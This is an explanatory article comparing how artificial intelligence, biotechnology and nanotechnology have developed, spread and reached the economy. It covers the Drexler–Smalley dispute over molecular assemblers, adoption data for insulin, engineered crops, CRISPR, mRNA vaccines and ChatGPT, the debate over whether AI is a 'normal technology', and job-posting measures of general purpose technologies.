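# AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology: how their effects on society compare, and whether AI is an agent or an instrument

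## The three technologies and the two questions

Since about 2000, forecasters, governments and critics of technology have often named artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nanotechnology together as the fields most likely to remake society. Two questions recur in writing about them. The first is how their effects compare, and in particular whether AI is outpacing the other two. The second is whether advanced AI acts as an independent agent or remains an instrument of the people who own and use it. Both answers depend on how the three terms are defined, and "nanotechnology" has two meanings so different that its leading advocates spent years arguing over them.

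### What each technology is

AI is the ability of computers to do some of what the human brain does. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists perceiving, reasoning, learning and solving problems among these abilities. The most familiar AI product is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to reply to users' messages. The unrealised ambition is a machine that can do everything a person can do, and do it better. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought that growth in computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

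Biotechnology is the deliberate use or alteration of living things and their molecules. It includes brewing beer, but the comparison with AI mainly concerns genetic engineering, which dates from 1973. One of its first products, human insulin made by bacteria, was already on sale when *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, explained the method to general readers. A machine adds nucleotides, the letters of DNA, to a growing chain one at a time in a chosen order. Enzymes taken from bacteria cut and splice the pieces into a working gene. A bacterium that carries the gene copies it into RNA, and its ribosomes, which build proteins in every cell, follow the RNA to make the protein. The ambition is to make nearly anything this way, and Stanford University describes a future in which bioengineers can grow whatever they learn to encode in DNA, wherever and whenever someone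 needs it.

Nanotechnology now usually means making and using materials and devices with features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms wide. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme, uses the same range. Because the definition concerns only size, it covers coatings, particles and circuits that have little else in common. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, gave stain-free trousers, or "nano-pants", as its example of a product.

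Drexler originally used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, the still unrealised goal of building products by using machines to place molecules precisely. He divided all technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once. Molecular technology would handle them individually, using "assemblers", devices that hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a later book by Drexler and co-authors, compares molecular manufacturing to an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms. Joy noted that, if it worked, the promised results included very cheap solar power, pocket supercomputers and almost any product at about the cost of wood.

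By 2003 so many people were using "nanotechnology" for anything small that Drexler had renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing". According to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, American lawmakers who voted to fund nanotechnology research believed they were investing in his vision, while industry's aims were closer to consumer products such as trousers.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

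Drexler's main opponent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, and who campaigned for the federal research programme. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He saw two obstacles. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so too few would fit in the tiny space where a reaction happens (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom would also bond to the finger that moved it and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

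The argument peaked two years later in four letters between the two men, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler opened by denying that he had ever proposed fingers. He said his assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry, much as they do in an enzyme or a ribosome.

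Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water would spoil. Biology never makes crystals of silicon, steel or titanium. Drexler therefore had to choose between an assembler that works in water, which could make little beyond the materials of living bodies, and a dry one, which would need chemistry that nobody knew.

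Drexler chose the dry approach and described desktop "nanofactories" without enzymes, living cells or roaming robots, in which conveyors carry molecular parts to positioning devices under computer control. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and the chemist relies on some being more reactive than others. In a nanofactory, the machinery would control which molecules meet and at what angle, preventing most unwanted reactions. He expected around a million reliable steps a second. Moving parts a million times smaller would run a million times faster, so each kilogram of factory would produce a million times as much.

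In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but said it would mostly be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a many-dimensional space, and a mechanical arm controls only a few of those dimensions. The list of reactions that mechanical positioning could steer would be "very, very short". A tool that did better would have to resemble an enzyme and be surrounded by liquid.

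Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether controlling the position of molecules is enough to control how they react. Drexler was right that he hadn't proposed the "fingers" Smalley criticized, and Smalley moved to a different objection. He asked for evidence that many of the reactions would work, and Drexler pointed to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Neither offered an experiment that settled the question. In a June 2004 letter, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That is his own count, and an unrefuted design is still far from one that can be built. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a nanofactory. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can follow a program and assemble complex molecules in water.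 A general-purpose version that works without water is unproven, but Smalley's letters don't show that it is impossible.

### How the three came to be grouped

*Engines of Creation* already covered all three technologies. It used genetic engineering as evidence that molecular machines work and as a route towards better ones. It presented AI as a complement to nanotechnology and as a second danger. Baum quotes a sentence in which Drexler warned of replicating assemblers and thinking machines together. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, compared AI and nanotechnology in the foreword. He thought nanotechnology could change material life more than the harnessing of electricity or the move from sticks and stones to metals and cement. Language and writing were the only precedents he could find for AI's effect on how people think.

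Joy's essay, which *Wired* published in April 2000, named the group "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics", or GNR. The essay was prompted by a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them, and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy grouped the three technologies because he feared that the products of each could copy themselves. Kurzweil kept the grouping, and in *Reinventing humanity* he called the "robotic" revolution the most powerful of the three, explaining that by robotic he mainly meant AI. He made this claim long before the chatbots that now seem to support it.

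Governments grouped the technologies differently. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a report on "converging technologies", edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. Its four fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. AI was not listed separately and fell somewhere between the last two.

The lists have kept changing. The ten fields in Stanford's 2026 review include AI and biotechnology but not nanotechnology, whose subject matter now overlaps with the chapters on materials science and semiconductors. This is weak evidence that nanotechnology has declined, because the editors chose fields partly by where Stanford has expertise, and they call the borders between fields "porous". But the overlap does make nanotechnology hard to assess, since much of its work now goes under other names.

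### Where the borders run

The chips that train and run AI models have transistors with features far smaller than 100 nanometres. By the size definition, then, AI runs on nanotechnology, which should get some of the credit for anything AI does. By Drexler's definition, the same chips are bulk technology. He used the silicon chip as an example of the old style, in which engineers project patterns of light onto a crystal. At the time, the parts of a circuit were measured in micrometres, which are a thousand times larger than nanometres. Chipmakers have since shrunk those parts into the nanometre range without ever placing molecules one by one, and Stanford University now rates chipmaking as the most precise manufacturing process in existence.

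The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are harder to classify. They deliver messenger RNA, instructions that the body's cells use to build a harmless piece of the virus. Bare RNA breaks down quickly and has trouble entering cells, so manufacturers enclose it in lipid nanoparticles, balls of fat about 100 nanometres across or somewhat less. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (Stanford University, 2025) credits the vaccines to synthetic biology, the branch of biotechnology that engineers new biological functions. But its foreword traces them to decades of university research, including work on getting mRNA into human cells, which is nanotechnology by any definition based on size.

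Designed proteins blur the borders between all three technologies. Drexler expected the first artificial molecular machines to be proteins made by bacteria. Models existed in nature, including the reversible rotary motor that drives some bacteria through water. But a protein is a chain that works only once it has folded into the right shape, and in 1986 biochemists could not predict the shape of a long natural chain. Drexler argued that engineers could get around this by choosing chains that fold predictably, which is easier. Researchers now have AI programs that predict many protein shapes well, and they use such programs to design new proteins. A designed protein that works as a motor or a switch is biotechnology because cells make it, nanotechnology because of its size and function, and partly a product of AI.

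An advocate of nanotechnology can rank it first by crediting it with chips, vaccines and protein design, but an advocate of AI can credit the chips and protein design to AI instead. A ranking that reverses when a single case is reassigned is not very useful. It is fairer to credit a shared case to every technology it required, even though the shares will then add up to more than 100%.

### What "impact" means

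"Impact" combines at least four things. Speed covers both how fast a technology improves and how fast people and firms adopt it, a process economists call diffusion. Breadth is the number of activities it changes. The broadest technologies are general purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and enable inventions in the sectors that use them. Stanford University likens AI to electricity and the internet, but also describes biotechnology as an emerging general purpose technology, so breadth does not obviously set AI apart. Size is how much a technology changes the places it reaches, for example in income, health or length of life. Danger is how much harm it could do, accidentally or deliberately, and how likely that harm is.

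A technology can be high on one of these and low on another. Insulin from bacteria matters a great deal to people with diabetes and to few others. Stain-free trousers could become common in shops within a season and change almost nothing. Molecular manufacturing would rank very high on size and danger if it worked, but so far it has no diffusion. Comparing the ambitions of one technology with the products of another is unfair, and it is easy to do without noticing.

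The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) puts biotechnology at about 5 percent of US GDP, with a doubling time of about seven years, or roughly 10 percent growth a year. These figures depend on which drugs, crops and industrial processes statisticians count as biotechnology.

### Agent or instrument

All four measures compare AI with biotechnology and nanotechnology as things of the same kind that differ only in degree. Many people think AI differs in kind, usually because they see it as an agent rather than an instrument. An agent, in the minimal sense, is a system that selects actions towards a goal and adjusts them to circumstances. An instrument is a thing whose effects follow from the purposes of the people who own or use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is among the best-known writers who call AI an agent.

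An engineered microbe may escape and multiply, and a nanoparticle may lodge in someone's lung, without anyone intending it. Neither works out how to achieve a goal. If an AI system does, and its goals can differ from its owner's, then it brings a risk that the other technologies lack, however fast or far they spread. The weak point of this argument is whether AI systems meet those two conditions. The industry sells "AI agents", systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, but a product name is not evidence of whose goals the system serves.

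Joy's essay quotes an early version of this choice from Kurzweil's book. The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski considered a future in which machines can do everything better than people, who either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control. In the first case, he imagined people coming to rely on the machines for decisions too complex for any human, until turning them off would amount to suicide, without the machines ever seizing power. In the second case, control would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work.

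This is speculation, and few people would choose to cite its source. But it separates the question of whether AI is an agent from the question of whether it is dangerous, which the debate often treats as one. People could lose control to machines that have no goals of their own, and an AI that remains a perfect instrument could still be a disaster for everyone who does not own it.

Deciding whether AI is an agent also doesn't determine how its effects compare with those of biotechnology and nanotechnology. AI could have the fastest, broadest, largest and most dangerous effects of the three and still be an instrument, as electricity is. It could also be an agent in some modest sense and lengthen human life less than biotechnology does.

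## How fast each technology has spread

A technology can work in the laboratory for thirty years before anyone sells it and then reach a billion people within a year, so it helps to time three intervals separately. Development time runs from the first working demonstration to the first product that ordinary customers can get. Uptake time runs from that product to wide use, which here means use by half of the people, firms or farms it is meant for. Impact time runs from wide use to a measurable effect, such as a change in health, output or price statistics, though this effect can also come before wide use or not at all.

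### Biotechnology

Genetic engineering began in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Five years later, scientists at the City of Hope hospital and Genentech, a company Boyer co-founded, got bacteria to make human insulin. The product took nine years to develop, counting from the 1973 experiment to its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration in October 1982. Uptake took longer because people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. Eli Lilly, which sold the new insulin, kept selling a pork version in the United States until the mid-2000s.

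*The spatial diffusion and adoption of rDNA methods* uses patents to trace how recombinant DNA methods spread from the San Francisco Bay area to other American cities. Their spread depended on distance, and on whether a city's inventors already worked on related problems and had ties to people who used the methods.

Engineered crops took longer to develop but spread much faster. Researchers made the first engineered plants in 1983, and American farmers began planting engineered soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. According to US Department of Agriculture data, soybeans that tolerate weedkiller rose from 17% of the country's soybean land in 1997 to 68% in 2001, and reached 94% in 2014. Farmers already owned the machinery to plant the new seed, and they could judge the result by autumn.

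European farmers could have bought similar seed, but very few have grown it. For years the European Union has let them grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it grows in Spain. The biology is the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so the difference must come from law, politics and what shoppers will accept.

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, spread quickly as a laboratory tool but slowly as a treatment. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in 2012 that they could program a bacterial enzyme to make the cut, and laboratories around the world were using the method within two or three years. British regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, for inherited blood disorders in November 2023, eleven years after the demonstration, and American regulators followed in December. Doctors have to remove a patient's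 blood stem cells, have them edited, and destroy the remaining marrow with chemotherapy before putting the edited cells back. At an American list price of $2.2 million, the therapy is a long way from reaching half of the people who could benefit.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech mRNA vaccine less than eleven months later, on 2 December. The two main makers of mRNA vaccines delivered more than three billion doses in 2021, and the vaccines were preventing deaths within months of their release. But researchers had first got mouse muscle to make a protein from injected mRNA in 1990. Counted from that experiment, development took thirty years, longer than for any other biotechnology product described here.

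### Nanotechnology and its trillion dollars

The spread of nanotechnology is hard to time because the field has no single method whose invention marks the start. Quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size, are about the clearest example. Physicists and chemists made them in the early 1980s. Sony put them in televisions in 2013, roughly thirty years later, and they have since become common in expensive screens. Nobody has demonstrated molecular manufacturing, so it has no timeline.

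A well-known forecast for nanotechnology comes from a 2001 report by the US National Science Foundation, edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. It predicted that products affected by nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year worldwide by about 2015. The total combined estimates for five industries: about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical catalysts and $70 billion for aerospace. The figure for drugs was roughly half of the industry's expected sales, on the assumption that half of its production would come to depend on nanotechnology in some way.

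The forecast came true early by the count of Lux Research, a market research firm whose survey had funding from the National Science Foundation. It put worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $731 billion in 2012 and above $1 trillion in 2013. The forecast was far too high judging by the US economic census of 2017, the first to have a category for firms that do research and development in nanotechnology. That category had about 3,700 firms, with some 171,000 employees and $42 billion in revenue.

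These two counts measure different things. Lux covered the world and included the price of finished goods that contain a nanomaterial, so a car with a few dollars' worth of nanoparticles in its coating could add its whole price to the total. The census covered one country and only firms that put themselves in the research category, which leaves out most chipmakers and drug companies. The true value that nanotechnology adds would lie between the two figures, but nobody has a good way to find it. The forecast had the same defect as Lux's count, so its apparent success mostly shows that both used a generous definition, and is poor evidence that nanotechnology spread quickly.

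### AI

Chatbots are built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, in November 2022. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that adoption since then has been exceptionally fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, sooner than almost any earlier product, and the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, have been growing severalfold each year. By September 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people worldwide.

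That is a large number for a product less than four years old, but the mRNA vaccines probably spread faster, reaching their first billion people within about a year. Governments helped by buying the doses and often pressing people to take them, while ChatGPT's users come back every week by choice. However, trying a free website takes less commitment than getting an injection.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The best American series comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could honestly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new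 one, so part of the jump in reported use between the two series comes from the change in wording.

On the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. TechInformed, citing a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports growth to 22% over eight months.

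These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighting firms by employment raises the 18% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Even so, AI is still far from widely used among firms. Individuals report more use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably do so even though their employer hasn't adopted it. The share had grown fastest in the survey's latest quarter, so it may have passed half by now.

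Epoch AI cites higher figures from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its customers buy. In Ramp's data, nearly 40% of businesses pay for AI products, and a simple S-shaped curve fitted to the data reaches about 80% by 2028. But firms that choose Ramp are unlikely to be typical, and the Census figures rose by only four percentage points in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, and the true date could well be earlier, but the Ramp curve is weak evidence that 80% of all firms will use AI by 2028.

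The share of American soybean land planted with engineered varieties rose by about 13 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2001, while the share of American firms using AI has recently risen by about 6 points a year. By these measures, engineered soybeans spread through the businesses they were meant for about twice as fast as AI is now spreading through businesses in general. However, the first figure measures land and the second measures firms, and a farmer who changes seed has less to rearrange than an insurer that changes how it handles claims.

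AI attracts the most investment of the three technologies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative totals about $45 billion from 2001 through its budget request for 2025, an amount the four companies plan to spend about every 23 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is mostly for buildings and machines, the second is public money for research, and neither is adjusted for inflation. Some of the $725 billion will also go to things other than AI, and a good part of it will buy chips with nanometre-scale features. Adjusting for these differences would still leave a large gap. That gap reflects how much AI companies expect people to use their products, and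 those expectations could be wrong.

### How slowly jobs spread

A broader record of earlier technologies suggests that the slow part of their spread starts after launch. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,286 technologies through American job advertisements. To identify the technologies, they searched about three million US patents for two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that didn't occur in ordinary English before 1970. They kept phrases from heavily cited patents, then used the layout of Wikipedia pages to separate technologies from things like diseases and management jargon. They gave each technology an "emergence year", when patents mentioning it began a sustained rise. Then they searched some 200 million online job postings and found 51 million from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

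Kalyani and colleagues measured how evenly each technology's jobs were spread across 917 urban areas. For each area, they divided its share of the technology's jobs by its share of all jobs, so the ratio would be 1 everywhere if the technology had spread evenly. They measured concentration with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these ratios divided by their mean and equals 0 when the spread is even. Among the technologies that company executives discussed most with investors, the coefficient starts at about 5.58 in the emergence year and falls by 0.068 a year. At that rate, jobs would be evenly spread after 82 years. When the researchers followed each technology over time, instead of comparing old technologies with young ones, the decline was faster and implied 54 years.

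Both numbers come from extending a straight line beyond the data, which cover technologies only up to about 30 years old. Over that period, concentration falls by roughly a third. A technology can also matter everywhere without its employment being spread perfectly evenly. The data do support a slow, steady spread, with no sign that it speeds up as a technology ages.

Jobs that involve using a technology spread more than twice as fast as jobs that involve researching, developing or producing it. Research, development and production jobs stay near the places that pioneered the technology, and for the most discussed technologies, more than half of those places are in Silicon Valley or the corridor from Boston to Washington. Skill requirements fall slowly. About 57% of a technology's jobs are in work that calls for a college degree in the year it emerges, and about 50% are 30 years later. Technologies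 spread most slowly across industries.

Kalyani and colleagues note that job postings describe vacancies, which may not match the jobs that firms fill, and can't show which jobs a technology destroys. They also note that once a technology is everywhere, employers stop mentioning it in advertisements, just as they no longer ask for experience with electricity. This is especially a problem for nanotechnology, because an advertisement for a smartphone salesperson won't mention the transistors inside the phones.

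The study also doesn't show whether AI is an exception. Its postings end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and its main results are averages over technologies as different as barcode readers and monoclonal antibodies. It does include machine learning, the approach behind modern AI, and dates it to 1994, so if AI breaks the pattern, it will have done so after a long and fairly ordinary start.

### Do institutions set the pace?

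Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the pattern to hold. They argue, in a 2025 essay and in the newsletter they named after it, AI as Normal Technology, that many steps lie between what AI can do and its effects on society. Many of the limits on those steps lie outside the AI system, so a better model doesn't remove them. They liken AI to electricity and expect profound changes, but over decades.

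Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, divides the chain into four stages and finds a brake on each:

- Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Researchers herd towards the same ideas, and they have used up most of what models can learn from the internet.
- Innovation turns methods into products, such as an AI code editor. A model that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to sell it as a way of doing that task.
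- In early adoption, individuals learn what the products are good for, which takes time, and more time where mistakes are dangerous.
- In adaptation, organisations, laws and norms change to fit.

The stages also affect each other. If AI now has to learn by doing, slow adoption slows invention, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

There is good historical evidence for the last stage. According to Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow*, electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Replacing one big steam engine with one big motor gained little, and owners had to redesign the building and its machines around many small motors. Economists call this kind of redesign co-invention. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review several studies of it in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. In one, hospitals that adopted electronic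 records in places with few health IT workers still had higher costs and little benefit six years later. Another found a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls after firms invest in IT and rises only later. It falls at first because firms are spending on training and reorganisation that doesn't yet show up as output.

Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that each hour of use yields an extra quarter of an hour's work. According to the newsletter, almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

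That last example also weakens the argument that adoption is slow because people learn slowly. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched automatically between quick and thinking models, and by the newsletter's own account, use of thinking models rose dramatically. Having to choose a model from a menu had been the barrier, and OpenAI removed it in a day. Some of what looks like slow human learning is bad product design, which companies can fix much faster than anyone can reform a hospital.

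In 2026 a blogger writing as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, granted that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical fields change slowly, but objected that Narayanan and Kapoor make arguments that understate AI's impact. Their figure for work hours can be criticized on the same grounds. Hours of use are a poor measure of the importance of a tool that finishes in a minute what used to take a morning, and they become a worse measure as the tool improves.

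Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the system, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Self-improvement would settle the dispute in Alexander's favour only if a much better AI could also do the co-invention, by redesigning the factory or drafting the new procedures. It could plausibly do a lot of that work, but it could not so easily pass a law or get a hospital's staff to accept the new procedures.

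Institutions can speed up a technology as well as hold it back, as European farm policy did with a crop that worked. American and British health policy brought a vaccine into use sooner. In 2020 governments ordered doses before the trials had finished, companies overlapped trial stages that they normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions set much of the pace, but that pace need not be slow. A rise in AI's share of work hours from a few percent to a third within several years would be strong evidence against their view. The Census figures so far fit their view better than Epoch AI's curve.

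### Where the clock starts

The choice of starting date determines which technology ranks as fastest by development time. The table gives the years to each product from three defensible starting dates.

| Product | From the founding idea | From a working method | From the last major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insulin (1982) | 29 (structure of DNA, 1953) | 9 (gene splicing, 1973) | 4 (insulin from bacteria, 1978) |
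| CRISPR therapy (2023) | 36 (odd DNA repeats noticed, 1987) | 11 (programmable cutting, 2012) | 4 (first patient treated, 2019) |
| Covid mRNA vaccine (2020) | 59 (discovery of mRNA, 1961) | 30 (protein made in mice, 1990) | under 1 (virus genome, 2020) |
| Quantum-dot television (2013) | 54 (Richard Feynman's lecture on building small, 1959) | about 30 (first dots, early 1980s) | 20 (reliable synthesis, 1993) |
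| ChatGPT (2022) | 66 (Dartmouth workshop on AI, 1956) | 5 (transformer, 2017) | under 1 (GPT-3.5 model, 2022) |

ChatGPT is the slowest of the five in the first column of figures and the fastest in the next. Counting from 1994, the date Kalyani and colleagues give for machine learning, it took 28 years, about as long as the mRNA vaccine took from its working method. Development time also depends on who has to give permission. A drug company must run trials before it sells a drug, while OpenAI could put a chatbot online when it liked, so part of AI's lead comes from not needing a regulator's approval.

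Uptake time is a more reliable measure, because launch dates are seldom disputed. Counted from launch, ChatGPT and the mRNA vaccines spread far faster among individuals than the other technologies did, and engineered soybeans spread faster among businesses than AI has. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months compares it with products that had reasons to grow more slowly. Social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads later proved somewhat disappointing.

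### Access is not effect

The other objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, including to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

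In biotechnology, too, the number of users can be a poor guide to medical benefit. Nearly everyone who takes insulin in rich countries now takes genetically engineered insulin, but reviews of trials that compared human with animal insulin found no clinically important difference in how well patients did. The main gain was a supply that didn't depend on slaughterhouses.

AI use is still only loosely linked to results. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes, firms became better at predicting how many of them would soon use AI, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

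## How many parts of the economy each technology reaches

A technology can spread quickly and still reach only a small part of the economy, as engineered soybeans did. Economists who study how widely a technology is used across the economy usually ask whether it is a general purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the early 1990s, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor in mind. Various writers have since called AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology general purpose technologies, so a comparison depends on how strictly one applies the term and on what one counts.

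### What makes a technology general purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) stressed continuing technical progress and the potential for use in a wide range of sectors. *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (Bresnahan 2010) lists three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement and complementary inventions in the sectors that apply the technology. Nails meet only the first criterion, because they have more or less stopped improving and a better nail would lead few builders to invent anything.

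Complementary inventions set up a feedback loop. A better chip makes it worthwhile for a carmaker to design electronic brakes. Orders from carmakers then give the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip, which makes it suitable for more uses. Most inventions increase an economy's productive capacity once, after which the returns diminish. According to *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022), the loop lets a general purpose technology increase that capacity several times. The paper's example is electricity, whose early uses were mostly street lights and street railways. Most of the productivity growth came later, from inventions such as household appliances and reorganised factories.

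The loop is hard to foresee because the people who could start it don't know enough about each other's business. In Bresnahan's formula, an inventor normally expects a profit of *Vλ − r*, where *V* is the value the invention creates, *λ* is the share of it the inventor can keep, and *r* is the cost of research and development. If the value depends on somebody in another industry inventing a use, the expected profit becomes *VλK − r*, where *K* is the inventor's knowledge of what that other industry might do. In the simplest case, *K* works like a probability. If an invention would be worth $100 million with its applications, the inventor could keep a fifth of that, and the research costs $10 million, the inventor would gain $10 million if the applications were certain to follow. If the inventor gives them only a 40% chance, the expected share is $8 million, which is less than the research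 costs, so the project isn't worth starting.

Selling an early, crude product lets people in other industries see it and work out what they would do with it. So early judgements about how widely a technology will be used are unreliable, including those of its inventors.

### Measuring how evenly a technology is spread

To measure how widely industries use each technology, Goldfarb and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists more often apply to incomes. If four industries each post 25 job advertisements for people with a certain skill, the Gini is 0. If one posts 70 and the others post 10 each, it is 0.45. If one posts all 100, it is 0.75.

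The formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where *x* is the number of postings in an industry, *x̄* is the average and *n* is the number of industries. It adds up the differences between all pairs of industries, counting each pair twice. When one industry has everything, six of these differences are 100 and the rest are 0, so the result is 600 ÷ (2 × 16 × 25), or 0.75. The maximum is always 1 − 1/*n*, which is why it stops at 0.75 for four industries. Goldfarb and colleagues used an official classification with about a hundred industries, for which the maximum is about 0.99.

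### The job-posting study

They used 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019, which Burning Glass Technologies had gathered from more than 40,000 online job boards. They started with the technologies listed since 1995 in the "hype cycle", a regular chart of emerging technologies by the consulting firm Gartner, and kept the 21 that Burning Glass also recorded as skills. These included machine learning, robotics, nanotechnology, CRISPR, blockchain and virtual reality. An advertisement counted towards a technology if it asked for at least one skill in that area.

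The researchers turned Bresnahan's three criteria into four measures. They measured wide use by the Gini coefficient of all a technology's job postings across industries. They measured continuing improvement by the number of research postings and by the share of the technology's postings that were for research. They measured invention in the sectors that apply the technology by the Gini coefficient of the research postings alone. They counted a posting as research if it listed a skill in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research, as about 2% of all postings did.

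Six of the 21 technologies concern data, and they often appeared in the same job postings. In 2019, for example, 54% of the postings that asked for natural language processing also asked for machine learning. The researchers therefore used machine learning to represent all six, which left 16 technologies to rank. The table gives the 2019 results for six of these 16, with ranks in brackets.

| Technology | All postings | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
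|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 152,002 | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 590,189 | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 105,108 | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 411,262 | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| Nanotechnology | 1,081 | 0.90 (14th) | 441 (12th) | 40.8% (2nd) | 0.94 (13th) |
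| CRISPR | 3,670 | 0.95 (15th) | 2,609 (5th) | 71.1% (1st) | 0.90 (11th) |

Machine learning ranked only fifth for how evenly its non-research jobs were spread across industries. Goldfarb and colleagues gave more weight to research jobs, where machine learning had both the most postings and the most even spread, because invention in the sectors that use them distinguishes general purpose technologies from others. They concluded that machine learning and the related data technologies are relatively likely to be a general purpose technology, and that nanotechnology in its current form is not.

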